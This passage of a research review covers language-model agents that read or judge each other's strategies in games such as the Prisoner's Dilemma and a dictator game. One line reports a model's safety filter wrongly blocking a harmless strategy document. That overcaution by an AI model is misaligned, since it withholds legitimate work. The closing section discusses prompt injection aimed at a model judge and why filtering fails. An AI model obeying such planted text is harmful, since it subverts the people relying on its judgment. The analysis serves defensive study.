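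This program never reads the opponent's current code, so it would get the lowest possible score for code use. But its whole strategy depends on code that the model read while planning, so a low score doesn't mean that code access had no influence. The program can't detect changes, however, so the copied rule would be out of date if the opponent rewrote its rule in the same meta-round.

### Programs that cooperate with similar programs

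In a smaller experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether a model could write a more tolerant version of CliqueBot, one that cooperates with similar programs as well as exact copies. They used DeepSeek-V3, which had done well on SPARC, and told it to compare programs by searching for keywords and patterns in the text. The model wrote the two programs in each pair separately, so it could not coordinate their texts. Each of the 10 pairs then played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

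The programs cooperated in 342 of their 400 moves (85.5%). After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. These totals are consistent with eight pairs that cooperated throughout and two that mostly did not, though other patterns are possible.

The result is encouraging for separately written programs, but it is weak evidence that they recognised each other. The prompt also advised the model to consider cooperating at the start and to fall back on a strategy such as tit for tat if the analysis was inconclusive. Two programs that followed this advice would cooperate in every round without learning anything from each other's code. The experiment included no defectors, so it didn't test whether the programs would refuse to cooperate with one. Some of the methods the prompt suggested look easy to fool, such as counting how often "DEFECT" and "COOPERATE"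 appear in the opponent's code. The last-placed program in the 2013 tournament had relied on a similar word search.

### Which instructions survive selection

For the population experiment, the researchers measured how many points on average each of the three types earned against each of the others. They put these averages into the replicator equation to see which types would spread. Prisoner's Dilemma matches lasted 50 rounds here instead of 10.

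In the Coin Game, every mixed population ended up with only payoff-maximising agents. The Prisoner's Dilemma had two stable end states, one with only cooperative agents and one with only deceptive agents, and the starting mix determined which one a population reached.

The condition for stability is simple. Write A(i, j) for the average payoff of type i against type j. A population made up entirely of type i can resist a few newcomers of type j if

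A(i, i) > A(j, i).

The cooperative population was stable because cooperative agents earned more from each other than either of the other types earned from them. This is encouraging for cooperative instructions, at least in a game where tit for tat is available. Oddly, a population of agents told to maximise their payoffs was not stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that instruction did not produce the programs that were hardest to displace.

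The stability of the deceptive population does not show that its agents benefited from deception. The population might have been stable because its agents cooperated with each other, or because they defected so much that no newcomer could do better, as in mutual defection. The analysis also relies only on average payoffs. If most of the Prisoner's Dilemma programs were variants of tit for tat, the averages for different types could be close, and small measurement errors could change which states appear stable.

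### Cooperation without any code to read

The experiments had no comparison group in which the agents could not see each other's code. The nearest substitute is a line of work that began shortly before with *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025). In that paper, models also wrote a strategy in English for conversion into Python, but neither the models nor the finished programs saw their opponents' code, so the programs could respond only to past moves.

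Willis and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. They collected 25 of each kind from each model under each of three prompting styles. The first style described the game directly, the second also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy, and the third disguised the game as a real situation such as a trade negotiation. GPT-4o converted all the strategies into code, and the programs played matches of 1,000 rounds.

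To simulate selection, the researchers used a Moran process, which works like replicator dynamics in a small population. Twelve players all play each other. A copy of one player, chosen with probability proportional to its total payoff, then replaces another player chosen at random. This repeats until all the players have the same attitude. If attitude made no difference to payoffs, each attitude would take over with a probability equal to its starting share.

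*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A follow-up, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), added four models from Chinese companies. The table gives the results for the direct prompting style. An aggressive majority means eight aggressive players and two of each of the other kinds. With noise, each move has a 10% chance of being flipped.

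| Model | Equal start: ended aggressive / cooperative / neutral | Aggressive majority: ended aggressive | Aggressive majority with noise: ended aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| *If attitude made no difference* | 33 / 33 / 33% | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 14 / 53 / 33% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 / 49 / 47% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 / 49 / 49% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 / 49 / 48% | 24% | 61% |
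| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 / 42 / 45% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 / 53 / 45% | 22% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 / 47 / 44% | 37% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1 / 46 / 53% | 19% | 77% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 / 49 / 49% | 17% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 / 49 / 43% | 45% | 72% |

Aggressive players rarely took over from an equal start for any of the ten models. Neutral strategies behaved much like cooperative ones, so most populations ended in cooperation even though players couldn't read each other's code. The reason is again retaliation, as Willis and colleagues observed that cooperative and neutral strategies tended to cooperate first and then broadly follow tit for tat.

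GPT-4o's result with an aggressive majority shows how much the starting mix can matter. Its aggressive strategies earned 1.81 points per round against each other, while its cooperative ones earned only 1.55 against them. Cooperative strategies made up for this by earning about 3 points from each other and from neutral ones. With eight aggressive players out of twelve, the two effects nearly cancel. A cooperative player's average payoffs from all 11 matches total 21.38, and an aggressive player's total 21.37. Aggressive strategies took over in 66% of runs, about their starting share. So a population can have both a cooperative and an aggressive stable state without any transparency, much like the two stable states Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found.

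The results for Kimi K2.5 are the most relevant comparison because it is a later version of Kimi-K2, the model used in the other experiment. Its cooperative strategies earned 3 points per round against each other. Its aggressive strategies earned 1.88 against cooperative ones and 1.07 against each other, so aggression was a poor choice against either kind of opponent. The two experiments are not directly comparable, since the Kimi K2.5 matches were much longer and the aggressive prompt did not ask for deception. Still, Kimi K2.5 wrote programs that cooperated and resisted exploitation without seeing any opponent's code.

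*Not a Monolith* also shows how much such results can depend on technical choices. In the earlier replication, each company's own model converted its strategies into code, so differences in coding skill could look like differences in willingness to cooperate. Zúñiga Bolívar therefore used GPT-5.4 Mini to convert the strategies of all four Chinese models. Willis and colleagues had already used a single converter, although the paper presents this as a departure from the original benchmark.

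Cooperation was the most common end state in 6 of the 12 combinations of four models and three prompting styles. When Zúñiga Bolívar had another model convert about a tenth of the strategies again, the count rose to 9. Every change was a swap between cooperative and neutral end states that were close in frequency. Under the direct prompt, the share of populations that ended aggressive changed by at most 4 percentage points for any model. It seems safe to say that aggression usually loses from an equal start, but not to rank the models by how often cooperation comes first.

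Noise is a bigger threat. With an aggressive majority and random errors, 52% to 80% of populations ended aggressive across the eight newer models and all prompting styles. Retaliation works less well when a player can't distinguish an accident from an attack. In principle, access to code could help, because a program could check whether its opponent had meant to defect, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not test this.

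Larger groups weaken retaliation too. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models for "selfish" and "collective" strategies. They had these strategies play games in groups, including a public goods game in which players' contributions are doubled and shared equally. They then simulated users who copy the models and instructions of more successful users. In groups of 4, the population kept 40% collective strategies and achieved 65% of the possible gain in welfare. In groups of 64, the figures fell to 11% and 4%. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so they could not punish a particular defector. Programs that read each other's code could in theory identify the defector, but the open-source experiments involved only two players at a time.

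### Did the models reach program equilibria?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that their agents reached "approximate program equilibria". In a program equilibrium, no agent can gain by switching to any other program, but their selection analysis only checks whether an agent would gain on average by switching to one of two other prompts. A population could pass this test and still be vulnerable to a program that none of the three prompts produced.

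Any analysis that starts from a fixed set of programs has this problem. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the library they chose. They note that adding strictly dominated programs, which always do worse than some program already in the library, leaves the equilibria unchanged, so the concern is that the library may be missing programs that would do well.

Tit for tat is an easy example of such a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two tit-for-tat programs earn 30 points each in a 10-round match. A program that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last one earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 against tit for tat, so two tit-for-tat programs are not in exact equilibrium. But no program can earn more than 32 against tit for tat in 10 rounds, so the largest possible gain is 2 points per match, or 0.2 per round. In a 50-round match it is still 2 points, or 0.04 per round.

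By this calculation, the word "approximate" is defensible for the Prisoner's Dilemma if the programs were close to tit for tat. But tit for tat doesn't use the opponent's code, so the same two programs would be just as close to equilibrium if the code were hidden. The Coin Game has no equally simple check, so the claim has less support there.

The last round would be a better place to look for an effect of transparency. When both players know which round is last, neither can be punished for defecting in it. If both will defect then, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning continues back to the first round. Defection in every round is therefore the only exact equilibrium outcome of an ordinary 10-round match. Programs that read each other's code can avoid this outcome by cooperating in the last round only with opponents whose code does the same. Sistla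 and Kleiman-Weiner do not report how often their agents cooperated in the last round.

They never claimed to have searched all possible programs. For future work, they propose treating the existing programs as a "restricted game" and using reinforcement learning to improve on them. A standard method of this kind repeatedly adds programs that do well against the current set, which would address the problem of missing programs. They also acknowledge that their games had only two players and that the training data may have contained known strategies.

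The ten meta-rounds were also a partial test of whether agents could exploit each other's programs. After the first meta-round, each agent could read its opponent's last program and look for a way to beat it. Deceptive agents were explicitly allowed to use tricks but still gained little. This is evidence that Kimi-K2 had difficulty finding large gains in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It is weaker evidence than a proper search for the best reply would give, because the opponent was rewriting its program at the same time, and a more capable model might have found weaknesses that Kimi-K2 missed.

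In slides for a talk on the paper, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner conclude more modestly that language models "have the ingredients" for open-source game theory to become useful in AI safety. The experiments support this. Kimi-K2 could analyse an opponent's program and write a working response to it, and the instructions it was given affected what it wrote.

Testing whether transparency increased cooperation would require running the same games with the code hidden. Researchers could hide it during planning, during play, or both, and compare the results with those under full access. This comparison would be cheap, since Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner spent less than $50 on model access for all their experiments.

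## Learning to respond to a policy that can be read

The Kimi-K2 agents revised their programs over only ten meta-rounds. With more rounds, agents that keep improving their replies to a readable opponent might learn to cooperate or might only get better at exploiting each other. Work on simpler learners suggests that the outcome depends on whether an agent considers how its own policy (its rule for choosing actions) will change the opponent's next revision.

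### Two learners that can predict each other

Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, studied reinforcement learners, which adjust their policies step by step to earn more. Two learners played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 40, 30, 10 and 0, adjusted their policies, and played again, for 1,000 updates. Each policy consisted of four probabilities:

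- the chance of predicting the opponent's move before acting
- the chance of cooperating without a prediction
- the chance of cooperating after predicting cooperation
- the chance of cooperating after predicting defection

Each learner had to act without a prediction at least 0.1% of the time, so that the two could not predict each other forever. These four numbers can describe Oesterheld's grounded simulation program, so the learners could in principle have found it.

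Ordinary learners moved each probability in the direction that would raise their own payoff if the opponent stayed the same, and they ended up always defecting. Hutter then started them close to the grounded program, with the first three probabilities at about 95% and the last at about 5%. They cooperated at first but began to cooperate less after a few hundred updates.

A calculation from these starting values helps explain the decay. It compares three replies to an opponent that begins near the grounded program.

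| Reply | Opponent's chance of cooperating | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 9.5% | 12.85 |
| Use the same policy as the opponent | 65.5% | 23.10 |
| Always cooperate | 95% | 28.50 |

Defection does badly, as intended. But unconditional cooperation does better than conditional cooperation, because two slightly unreliable copies keep reacting to each other's predicted mistakes. Each learner therefore predicts less and cooperates unconditionally more often. Once a learner has mostly stopped predicting, its opponent learns to defect, since it can do so without losing much.

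PrudentBot addresses this problem by exploiting unconditional cooperators, which removes the reward for becoming one. Hutter's learners could not adopt that policy because they could respond only to the opponent's predicted move, not to the reason behind it.

Cooperation did emerge when Hutter used learners that anticipate each other's updates. One of the two methods was LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness". Let θ_A and θ_B be the two policies and V_A and V_B the players' payoffs. An ordinary learner A tries to increase V_A(θ_A, θ_B). A LOLA learner tries to increase

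V_A(θ_A, θ_B + η ∇V_B),

where ∇V_B is the direction in which B would change its own policy to earn more, and η is the size of the step that A expects B to take. Since ∇V_B depends on A's policy, A now benefits from giving B a reason to cooperate. It keeps predicting B's move because B would otherwise learn to defect.

LOLA learners cooperated in almost every experiment when η was about three times the learners' actual step size. Two such learners averaged 29.8 of the 30 points available from full cooperation. With η at thirty times the step size, the average fell to 23.9. SOS, a more cautious variant of LOLA, gave similar results. So transparency can lead learners to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in these experiments it did so only when they also took account of each other's learning.

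The same methods worked much less well in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Hutter kept the payoffs of 40, 30 and 0, but gave both players −30 if neither swerved. With ordinary learners, one player ended up always swerving and the other never swerving, for an average of 20 points. Two LOLA learners with η at three times the step size averaged only 21.2. Against a LOLA learner with a smaller η, a learner with this larger η averaged 33.0 and its opponent 9.8. Simplified versions of both methods, with a large η, could end with neither player swerving, since each learner updated as if the other would give way.

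In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can aim for mutual cooperation. In Chicken, each player prefers a different equilibrium and can use its influence over the opponent to push for the one it prefers.

### From network weights to source code

Hutter's policies were easy to read because they contained only four numbers. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains why neural networks are harder to read. A network may have millions or billions of weights, and a second network would need an enormous input layer to read them all. If each network had to read the other, both would have to keep growing. Weights also describe behaviour poorly, because rearranging a network's hidden units changes the list of weights but not what the network does, so two very different lists can describe the same policy.

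Their solution is to write each policy as source code and have a language model read it. The model serves as an approximate interpreter: it works out from the opponent's code what the opponent is likely to do, without having to prove anything, and then writes a program in reply. Lin and colleagues call their procedure Programmatic Iterated Best Response. It works as follows:

1. Each of two agents starts with a program, and one agent takes the first turn.
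2. The model receives a description of the game and the other agent's source code, and writes a reply.
3. The system runs the new program in a sandbox and returns any error messages to the model.
4. The new program plays several episodes against the other agent's program, which stays fixed. The model receives a record of the states, moves and rewards.
5. A tool called TextGrad turns this feedback into written suggestions and uses them to revise the model's instructions. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat a set number of times.
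6. The system records the two agents' combined payoff, and the other agent takes its turn.
7. After the last turn, the system returns the pair of programs with the highest combined payoff.

Lin and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini on four tasks. Three were matrix games in which both agents always received the same payoff. The fourth was a foraging task in which two agents moved around a 5-by-5 grid and had to pick up each piece of food together.

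| Task | Best combined payoff | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple coordination game | 6 | Reached immediately |
| Climbing Game | 22 | Reached immediately |
| Penalty Game | 20 | Reached after one update |
| Foraging | about 0.55 | Approached in some episodes, but the average was unstable and fell in later updates |

The paper has no baselines, so it doesn't show how much the agents gained from reading each other's code. The Climbing Game, in which both players receive the amount in the cell they jointly choose, is a good example of this problem.

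| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Suppose the column player starts by choosing at random. The row player's best reply is row 3, which averages 3.7 points. The column player's best reply to row 3 is column 2, and the row player's best reply to that is row 2. Both now get 7 and neither can gain by moving alone, so players who always made exact best responses would stay there. The agents in the experiment instead got 11 each straight away. The model probably found the 11 in the game's description and aimed for it, which didn't require reading any code. Reading code would still have helped the second agent check that the first had really chosen row 1.

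The final programs for this game are also very simple. Each always plays its first action and contains a comment explaining that the opponent does the same. One comment also includes the lines "I am committing to cooperation. Please match me." This is cheap talk, but it could influence a model that reads the file.

### Coordinating is easier than deterring defection

Lin and colleagues tested only tasks in which the agents had a common interest, where an agent that reads a cooperative program has an incentive to cooperate with it. In a social dilemma, where each agent can gain at the other's expense, an agent that reads the same program has an incentive to defect unless the program's cooperation is conditional.

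The paper includes a proof that two FairBots can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but no experiment on that game, which is neither fully cooperative nor zero-sum. Lin and colleagues argue that sharing code makes sense in fully cooperative settings, where nobody gains from deception, and in self-play for zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

Their procedure would probably fail there as it stands. The model reads the opponent's code while writing a program, but the finished program does not read anything. If both programs start by always cooperating, with the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first agent's best reply is to defect, for a combined payoff of 5. The second agent then defects too, which lowers the total to 2, and neither has any reason to change again. Because the procedure returns the recorded pair with the highest total, it would return the pair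 in which one agent exploits the other.

Letting the finished programs read each other would solve only part of the problem. Against FairBot, both FairBot and CooperateBot earn 3, the highest possible payoff. Since CooperateBot is simpler, the model might well write that, and the other agent's best reply would then be to defect. Hutter observed a similar decay. Checking the opponent earns nothing extra while the opponent cooperates, so an agent that looks only at its current payoff can stop checking. A language model might foresee the danger if asked to, but this procedure doesn't reward it for doing so.

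In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had models improve programs for social dilemmas. In one dilemma, Cleanup, ten agents collect apples that grow only if some agent gives up points to clean a river. Gemini 3.1 Pro's first programs earned a combined 0.45 points per time step on average. After three revisions, its programs earned 1.79 when the only feedback was the average reward, and 2.75 when the model also received measures such as how equally the agents shared the rewards. With this extra feedback, the model wrote programs that assigned more agents to cleaning when pollution rose.

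These are large improvements, but all ten agents ran the same program. If that program had never cleaned, every agent would have done worse. The model therefore had to work out a good division of labour, but it did not have to protect the group from an agent with different code.

### Best responses to a population of programs

One way to keep programs checking their opponents is to make each new program play against a range of them. Suppose half the opponents are FairBots and half always defect. FairBot then averages 2 points, CooperateBot 1.5 and a defector 1, so the best reply among the three is to cooperate conditionally. Without the defectors, FairBot would no longer score higher than CooperateBot.

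Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues, in *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies*, built a system of this kind for checkers. They started with three programs written by a small model, CodeLlama-7b, and had every pair play 1,000 games. They used the results to calculate an approximate equilibrium, which gives each program a weight. They then gave the model the code of a combined opponent that picks one of the programs at random according to those weights, and the model wrote several candidates intended to beat it. They added the most successful candidate to the set of programs and repeated the process.

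After five rounds, the three original programs held only about a quarter of the equilibrium weight. They would have held three-eighths, or 37.5%, if the five new programs had been no better. Bachrach and colleagues did not test the programs against outside opponents, and they left open how to adapt the method to cooperative games.

In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) developed the approach further with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their system could revise a program several times before adding it, and could give the model summaries of its opponents instead of their code. After 20 rounds of additions, they tested the resulting strategies in 1,000-throw matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs written by people, most of them for past competitions.

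| How the system produced its programs | Average score | Loss to the most damaging opponent |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no information about opponents | 135 | 614 |
| One attempt, with summaries of opponents | 130 | 67 |
| Repeated revision, with opponents' code | 160 | 38 |
| Evolutionary search (AlphaEvolve) | 51 | 25 |
| Reinforcement learning with a neural network | −109 | 423 |

Information about opponents made little difference to the average score but cut the worst loss by almost 90%. When the model had only one attempt, summaries generally worked better than raw code, though the results with code varied widely between runs. The system also did better when the model saw the five highest-weighted opponents than when it saw only those with a significant share of the weight. Hennes and colleagues suggest that a model shown a single opponent writes a program that beats that opponent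 and loses to others. A conditional cooperator that stops guarding against defectors would have much the same weakness.

These experiments used zero-sum games, where players gain nothing by cooperating, but they still test whether models can take advantage of code they read. Rahmani and colleagues found that reconstructed programs helped models beat opponents whose code was hidden. They also gave five models the true code of the same fixed opponents, and all five won even more often. GPT-5's advantage over playing without any code faded over five rounds because it learned nearly as much from match results. Some weaker models kept their advantage.

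The benefit is less clear when both sides can read. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) let three models see each other's previous programs in Core War, a game in which programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer. The ranking stayed the same, but GPT-5's share of rounds won rose by 7.8 percentage points to 74.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 1.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.5. GPT-5 opened its opponent's code in only 12.8% of rounds, compared with 99.3% for Claude, so reading more often did not bring more wins.

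## Strategies written in plain language and judged by a language model

None of the programs in these experiments could consult a language model during play, so any judgment about opponents had to be coded in advance, often as a crude keyword search. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) removes this restriction by replacing the programs with strategies written in prose, which a language model applies. Glass reasons that a sensible entrant in an open-source game would now submit a program that sends the opponent's code to a language model and acts on the model's summary. Such a program does almost nothing itself, so players may as well write their strategies in prose.

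Willis and colleagues also started from prose, but converting it to Python resolved any ambiguities. In Glass's game, a model interprets the prose again for every pairing, while also reading the opponent's document.

Prose can be precise enough to stand in for a program, at least in simple cases. *GENSTRAT* includes prose descriptions of 100 game-playing programs. Independent readers who saw only the descriptions correctly predicted the program's move in all 755 sampled situations. Models also won 0.72 more chips per game against a program when they received its code and description. Glass's documents leave more room for interpretation because they respond to each other, while the *GENSTRAT* programs responded only to the visible state of the game.

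### The rules and the payoffs

In a dictator game, one player, the dictator, decides how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the recipient, has no say. In Glass's version the sum is 60, and the dictator can either SHARE, which gives each player 30, or TAKE, which gives the dictator everything. A player who receives v gets a utility of ln(1 + v), so each extra unit of money is worth less the more a player already has.

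Sharing therefore lowers the dictator's utility by ln 61 − ln 31 ≈ 0.68 and raises the recipient's by ln 31 ≈ 3.43. Glass calls the ratio of these two numbers, about 5.07, the exchange rate. A document gains overall by sharing with five more opponents if this leads just one more to share with it. The gain from cooperation comes entirely from the utility function. If utility equaled money, sharing would move 30 units from one player to the other and the exchange rate would be 1.

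For each pairing, Claude Opus 4.6 received the rules, the dictator's document and the recipient's document. Its instructions were to follow only the dictator's strategy, reason about what that strategy implied, and output SHARE or TAKE. Every document played every other one in both roles, and also played a copy of itself. Adding up the two roles gives the following payoffs to the row player:

| | Other player shares | Other player takes |
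|---|---|---|
| **Shares** | 6.87 | 3.43 |
| **Takes** | 7.55 | 4.11 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, since taking earns a player 0.68 more whatever the other player does. The temptation is mild, though, because each player earns 2.76 more when both share than when both take, about four times what a player gains by taking from a sharer. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both differences are 2.

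### Nine documents

The tournament had nine documents totaling about 500 words. The counts in the table include each document's match against a copy of itself.

| Document | Rule | Shares given | Shares received | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with me | 8 | 8 | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Take from selfish players and from those who are generous to selfish players | 3 | 7 | 59.01 |
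| Chivalry | Treat recipients as they would treat someone who always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | Share with players who follow similar norms of reciprocity | 7 | 7 | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | Share with players who seem kind or cooperative | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | Share if copies of the recipient would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | Share with players whose decisions depend on the recipient in a non-trivial way | 7 | 6 | 52.86 |
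| Generous | Always share | 9 | 5 | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Always take | 0 | 1 | 40.43 |

The two counts determine the score:

score = 9 ln 61 − 0.68 × (shares given) + 3.43 × (shares received).

Selfish avoided the loss from sharing nine times, but only Generous shared with it. Generous received no share from Selfish or from three conditional documents, which did not share with Generous because it shares with everyone.

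One strategy weakly dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Mirror weakly dominates Generous. Cooperation coalition weakly dominates Selfish because it takes from Generous just as Selfish does and also receives shares from six other documents. Every document except the top three is weakly dominated.

Glass concludes that conditional cooperation dominates. This is a fair description of Mirror, which shares with exactly the documents that share with it, but it fits the runner-up, Cooperation coalition, less well. Cooperation coalition took from four documents that shared with it and finished only 0.05 points behind Mirror. It would have come first if the decisions had been the same and the endowment had been below about 57. It would also have won if the tournament had included a second copy of Generous, because it earns 0.68 more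 from Generous than Mirror does.

The low scores of the unconditional documents are a more reliable result, but they also depend on which documents are in the pool. Glass acknowledges that no document can dominate all possible rivals, because someone can always write another that recognises it and treats it differently. Generous, for example, would no longer be weakly dominated if the pool gained one document that shared only with unconditional sharers.

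Research on Axelrod's tournaments for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows that a strategy's success in a small pool can depend heavily on the other entrants. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the 63 original programs and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat, the original winner, won about 63% of the runs. But when they added 209 other strategies, the best of the original programs came 16th, and tit for tat finished lower. The original field had suited tit for tat because many entrants knew that it had won the first tournament and designed programs to cooperate with it. Glass's pool similarly suits cooperative strategies, as seven of the nine documents reward some form of cooperation.

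Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, as in the open-source game, but Glass argues that authors don't know what others will submit. An author who gives every document in the pool some chance of appearing should prefer Cooperation coalition to Selfish, because it never earns less and sometimes earns more. This argument holds only if authors believe that some others will cooperate.

### Two rules that punish each other

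Cooperation coalition and Chivalry both share with Mirror and take from Selfish, but they take from each other because they treat Generous differently. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because Generous shares with Selfish and so helps defectors do well. Chivalry has to treat its opponent as that opponent would treat an unconditional sharer. Cooperation coalition would take from an unconditional sharer, so Chivalry takes from Cooperation coalition. Cooperation coalition classes anyone who won't share with it as selfish, so it takes from Chivalry.

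Each gets 4.11 from the encounter, whereas mutual sharing would have given each 6.87. Glass calls this perhaps a more realistic picture of failed first contact between civilisations than simple exploitation, because each side correctly sees that the other violates its moral code. The all-or-nothing choice makes the conflict worse. If dictators could choose other divisions, they could express disapproval with a smaller penalty, and Glass estimates that the loss would be less than a tenth as large.

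To see which rule would spread, Glass models a population in which authors favour documents that earn more. Let f_i be the share of document i and R_i its average payoff against the population. An equilibrium satisfies

f_i = e^(βR_i) / Σ_k e^(βR_k),

where β sets how strongly payoffs influence the authors' choices. Glass picks a starting mix, calculates the payoffs, uses the formula to get new shares, and repeats until the shares settle. Unlike in replicator dynamics, no document ever disappears completely, but its share can become tiny.

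At β = 20, the process has two stable end states:

| Equilibrium | Main documents | Share of 2,000 random starts |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator, about a third each | 79.6% |
| Protection | Mirror 30%, Chivalry 19%, and Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous 17% each | 20.4% |

Nearly every encounter ends in mutual sharing in both equilibria, and total welfare differs by only 0.3% between them. However, unconditional sharers nearly vanish in the first equilibrium and survive in the second.

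Enforcement has an early advantage because Cooperation coalition earns 0.15 points more per encounter than Chivalry in an evenly mixed population. At β = 20, this small difference makes Cooperation coalition about 20 times as common as Chivalry after a single step. The protection equilibrium also needs a larger endowment. Below about 26, the loss from one withheld share no longer outweighs what Cooperation coalition gains by taking from the others, so only enforcement is stable.

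Glass drew the starting mixes uniformly from all possible mixes of these nine documents. There is no reason to think real authors would choose that way, so the 79.6% is not an estimate of how often real populations would end up in enforcement.

Glass also calculates which document altruistic authors should submit if they care about everybody's total payoff. A group of altruists all submit the same document, and the other authors adjust. Cooperation coalition came first for every group size from 5% to 50% of the population, with Chivalry and Mirror almost level. Generous always came eighth of nine, because self-interested authors responded with documents that exploited it. In a related calculation where each altruist chose separately, the protection equilibrium disappeared once about 11% of authors cared only about total welfare.

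### A rule with two consistent answers

Mirror shares if the recipient would share with it. When two Mirrors meet, each one's decision depends on the other's. They follow the rule whether both share or both take, so reasoning about the rule alone cannot decide between the two outcomes.

The same problem comes up less directly when Mirror faces Universalizability, a pairing for which Glass prints the judge's full reasoning. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, had to work out whether Universalizability would share with Mirror, which depends on the circular question of whether a population of Mirrors would share with each other. It decided that they would, comparing them to tit-for-tat players and finding no reason for symmetry to produce defection. But symmetry gives no reason for cooperation either, because mutual taking is as symmetric as mutual sharing.

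Glass accepts that logic alone does not determine the answer and defends it based on what the strategy's writer intended. Someone who writes "I will treat you as you would treat me" probably has something like tit for tat in mind, which starts by cooperating. A Mirror that always took from other Mirrors would punish the players it was meant to reward.

This is a sensible reading, but it means the cooperation comes partly from the judge. Mirror's text does not ensure that two copies cooperate, as the code of FairBot or of Oesterheld's grounded program does. If the judge had chosen TAKE in Mirror's matches against itself and Universalizability, with all other decisions unchanged, Mirror would have scored 53.5 and come fifth.

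An author could avoid this dependence by adding a sentence such as "if both answers are consistent, share". Chivalry's rule avoids the circularity because it is based on how the recipient would treat someone who always shares, which doesn't depend on what Chivalry would do.

### Whether other judges agree

Glass had two other models judge all 81 pairings again. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of them (97.5%), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78 (96.3%). The two newer judges agreed with each other on 93.8%. Fable's safety filters wrongly flagged Chivalry's document as a cybersecurity risk and blocked eight rounds involving it, so Claude Opus 4.8 decided those.

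The percentages include many easy cases. Generous and Selfish decide the same way whatever they read, which accounts for 18 pairings. All seven conditional documents take from Selfish, which accounts for seven more. The other 56 pairings require some interpretation, and the judges disagreed on five of them, or 9%.

Those five could change the winner. One is whether Chivalry should share with Conditional cooperator. If it did, Conditional cooperator would gain 3.43 points and win the tournament with 59.73. Two others are whether Cooperation coalition should punish Anti-exploiter and whether it should punish Universalizability. If it shared with either one instead, that strategy would tie with Mirror. None of the disputed decisions affects the scores of Generous or Selfish, so the bottom of the table is much more reliable than the top.

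In this game, a document loses 3.43 points if it is the recipient and misses a share because the judge misunderstands it, compared with 0.68 points if it mistakenly shares as dictator. Writers therefore have a strong incentive to write rules that any judge will interpret the same way. Prose has an advantage over exact text comparison here, because a judge can recognise the same rule in different words.

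Agreement between models also doesn't rule out a shared bias. All three judges were presumably trained on a lot of text about tit for tat, which may be why they resolve Mirror's circular rule the same way.

### Documents written to manipulate the judge

Glass had announced an earlier version of the game on LessWrong in 2025, in a post called *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. A commenter objected that the best strategy might be a text that makes any model reading it act in the author's favour, whatever the opponent's document says. The game would then reward skill at prompt-writing instead of cooperation. The commenter suggested going back to programs, which people could summarise in plain language afterwards.

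Glass replied that the organiser reads every submission and rejects clear attempts at prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to a model in text that it is only supposed to process. Glass also replied that programs had proved unworkable, because a program complex enough to analyse others is too complex for them to analyse. The 2013 tournament supports this point about analysis, but the grounded program can run its opponent instead of analysing it.

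The first reply is weaker. Manual review can keep a small research tournament clean, but it catches only the attempts that a person recognises and would be impractical for large numbers of AI agents reading each other's policies. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that filtering is difficult because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. It treats everything in the prompt as text to continue. Marking text as data makes an attack harder, and Glass's prompt does this by placing the recipient's document in a tagged block of numbered lines. Blocking suspicious phrases is less useful because an attacker can always find another wording.

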